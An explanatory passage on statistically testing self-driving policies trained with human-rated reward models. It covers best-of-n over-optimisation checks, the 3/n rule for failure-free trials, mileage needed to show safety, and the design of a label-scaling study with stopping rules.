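An easy way to check for over-optimisation is to test the trajectories that the reward model scores highest. The engineer samples 4, 16, 64 and 256 trajectories per scene, takes the highest-scoring one from each set, and runs it in a simulator that detects collisions. If collisions become more frequent as the number of samples grows, policy training will probably make them more frequent too. Chen and colleagues' reward model showed a hint of this with only four plans per scene, when the plans it selected scored slightly lower on avoiding collisions than the driving model's usual plans.

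The policy itself needs a closed-loop test. Engineers can remove one category of hazard, such as furniture on the road, from the driving data, the labels and the simulated training, and then test the car on that category. Repeating this for each of Waymo's eleven categories would show how much performance drops when the car has not been prepared for a hazard. Real hazards may be stranger than any of the eleven, so the test probably underestimates the drop.

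Average scores can hide such a drop, as they did for Rao and colleagues' planner.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

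| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 63 | 4.8% |
| 479 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% |

The first two rows match the number of scenes in Poutine's held-out experiment and in Waymo's rated set. Neither set establishes these bounds for Poutine, because a good rating for a planned path does not show that the car would complete the drive without a crash, and because the final model was trained on all 479 scenes.

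Testing on hard scenes provides more evidence per trial. If a car meets one such scene every 3,000 miles, 479 trials without a failure put an upper bound of about one per 479,000 miles on the rate of failures in hard scenes. The calculation assumes that the test scenes represent those on the road, and it leaves out failures in scenes that looked easy.

The 3/n rule also explains why road deaths are hard to use as evidence. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because it requires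 nearly a hundred deaths.

Waymo reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be 2.4 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Less severe crashes happen more often, so they provide evidence sooner. In Waymo's own comparison, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over the same distance. This is strong evidence about the whole driving system, but not about a particular reward model. The miles also cover several versions of the software, and a retrained policy may fail in new ways.

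### A study that could measure how much data is enough

A team that wants to know how many labels its car needs could collect 4,000 rated scenes and train policies on 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 of them. Each set should contain all the smaller ones, so that the results show the effect of adding labels. The team should repeat this with the scenes in several random orders, in case one order puts the most useful scenes first. It also needs to compare these policies with one that gets the same amount of extra training without human ratings.

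Every budget needs repeated training runs. If the difference between Li and colleagues' two runs is typical, detecting a gain of 0.08 in Waymo's rater feedback score would take about four runs per budget, though two runs are a weak basis for the estimate.

The safety score has to stay separate from everything used in training. It could count at-fault collisions, road departures and illegal manoeuvres in closed-loop tests, and nobody should use it to choose between versions of a policy. Detecting an increase in collisions from 2% of scenes to 3% takes about 3,800 scenes per policy, or fewer if both policies are tested on the same scenes.

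For the preference score, people who supplied none of the training labels should compare each trained policy with the starting policy, without knowing which is which. About 1,500 comparisons per policy, if spread across many raters, would fairly clearly show a 5-point difference between policies trained on different numbers of labels. Some scenes should come from cities that appear in neither the driving data nor the labels, with results for those cities reported separately.

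The team should write down its stopping rule before it sees any results. It could stop collecting labels once two successive doublings of the label count have each raised the preference score by less than 5 points. That rule can show when more labels no longer improve the driving style, but the policy may still be unsafe at that point.

Safety needs its own rule, because a team that keeps adjusting and retesting will eventually pass by chance. A policy that fails in 1% of scenes has a 5% chance of passing 300 without a failure. If the team tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The team can guard against this by limiting the number of attempts in advance, using new scenes each time and setting a stricter standard. To claim a failure rate below 0.1%, a team allowed one attempt needs 3,000 scenes without a failure. A team allowed five attempts needs about 4,600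 within the attempt that passes.
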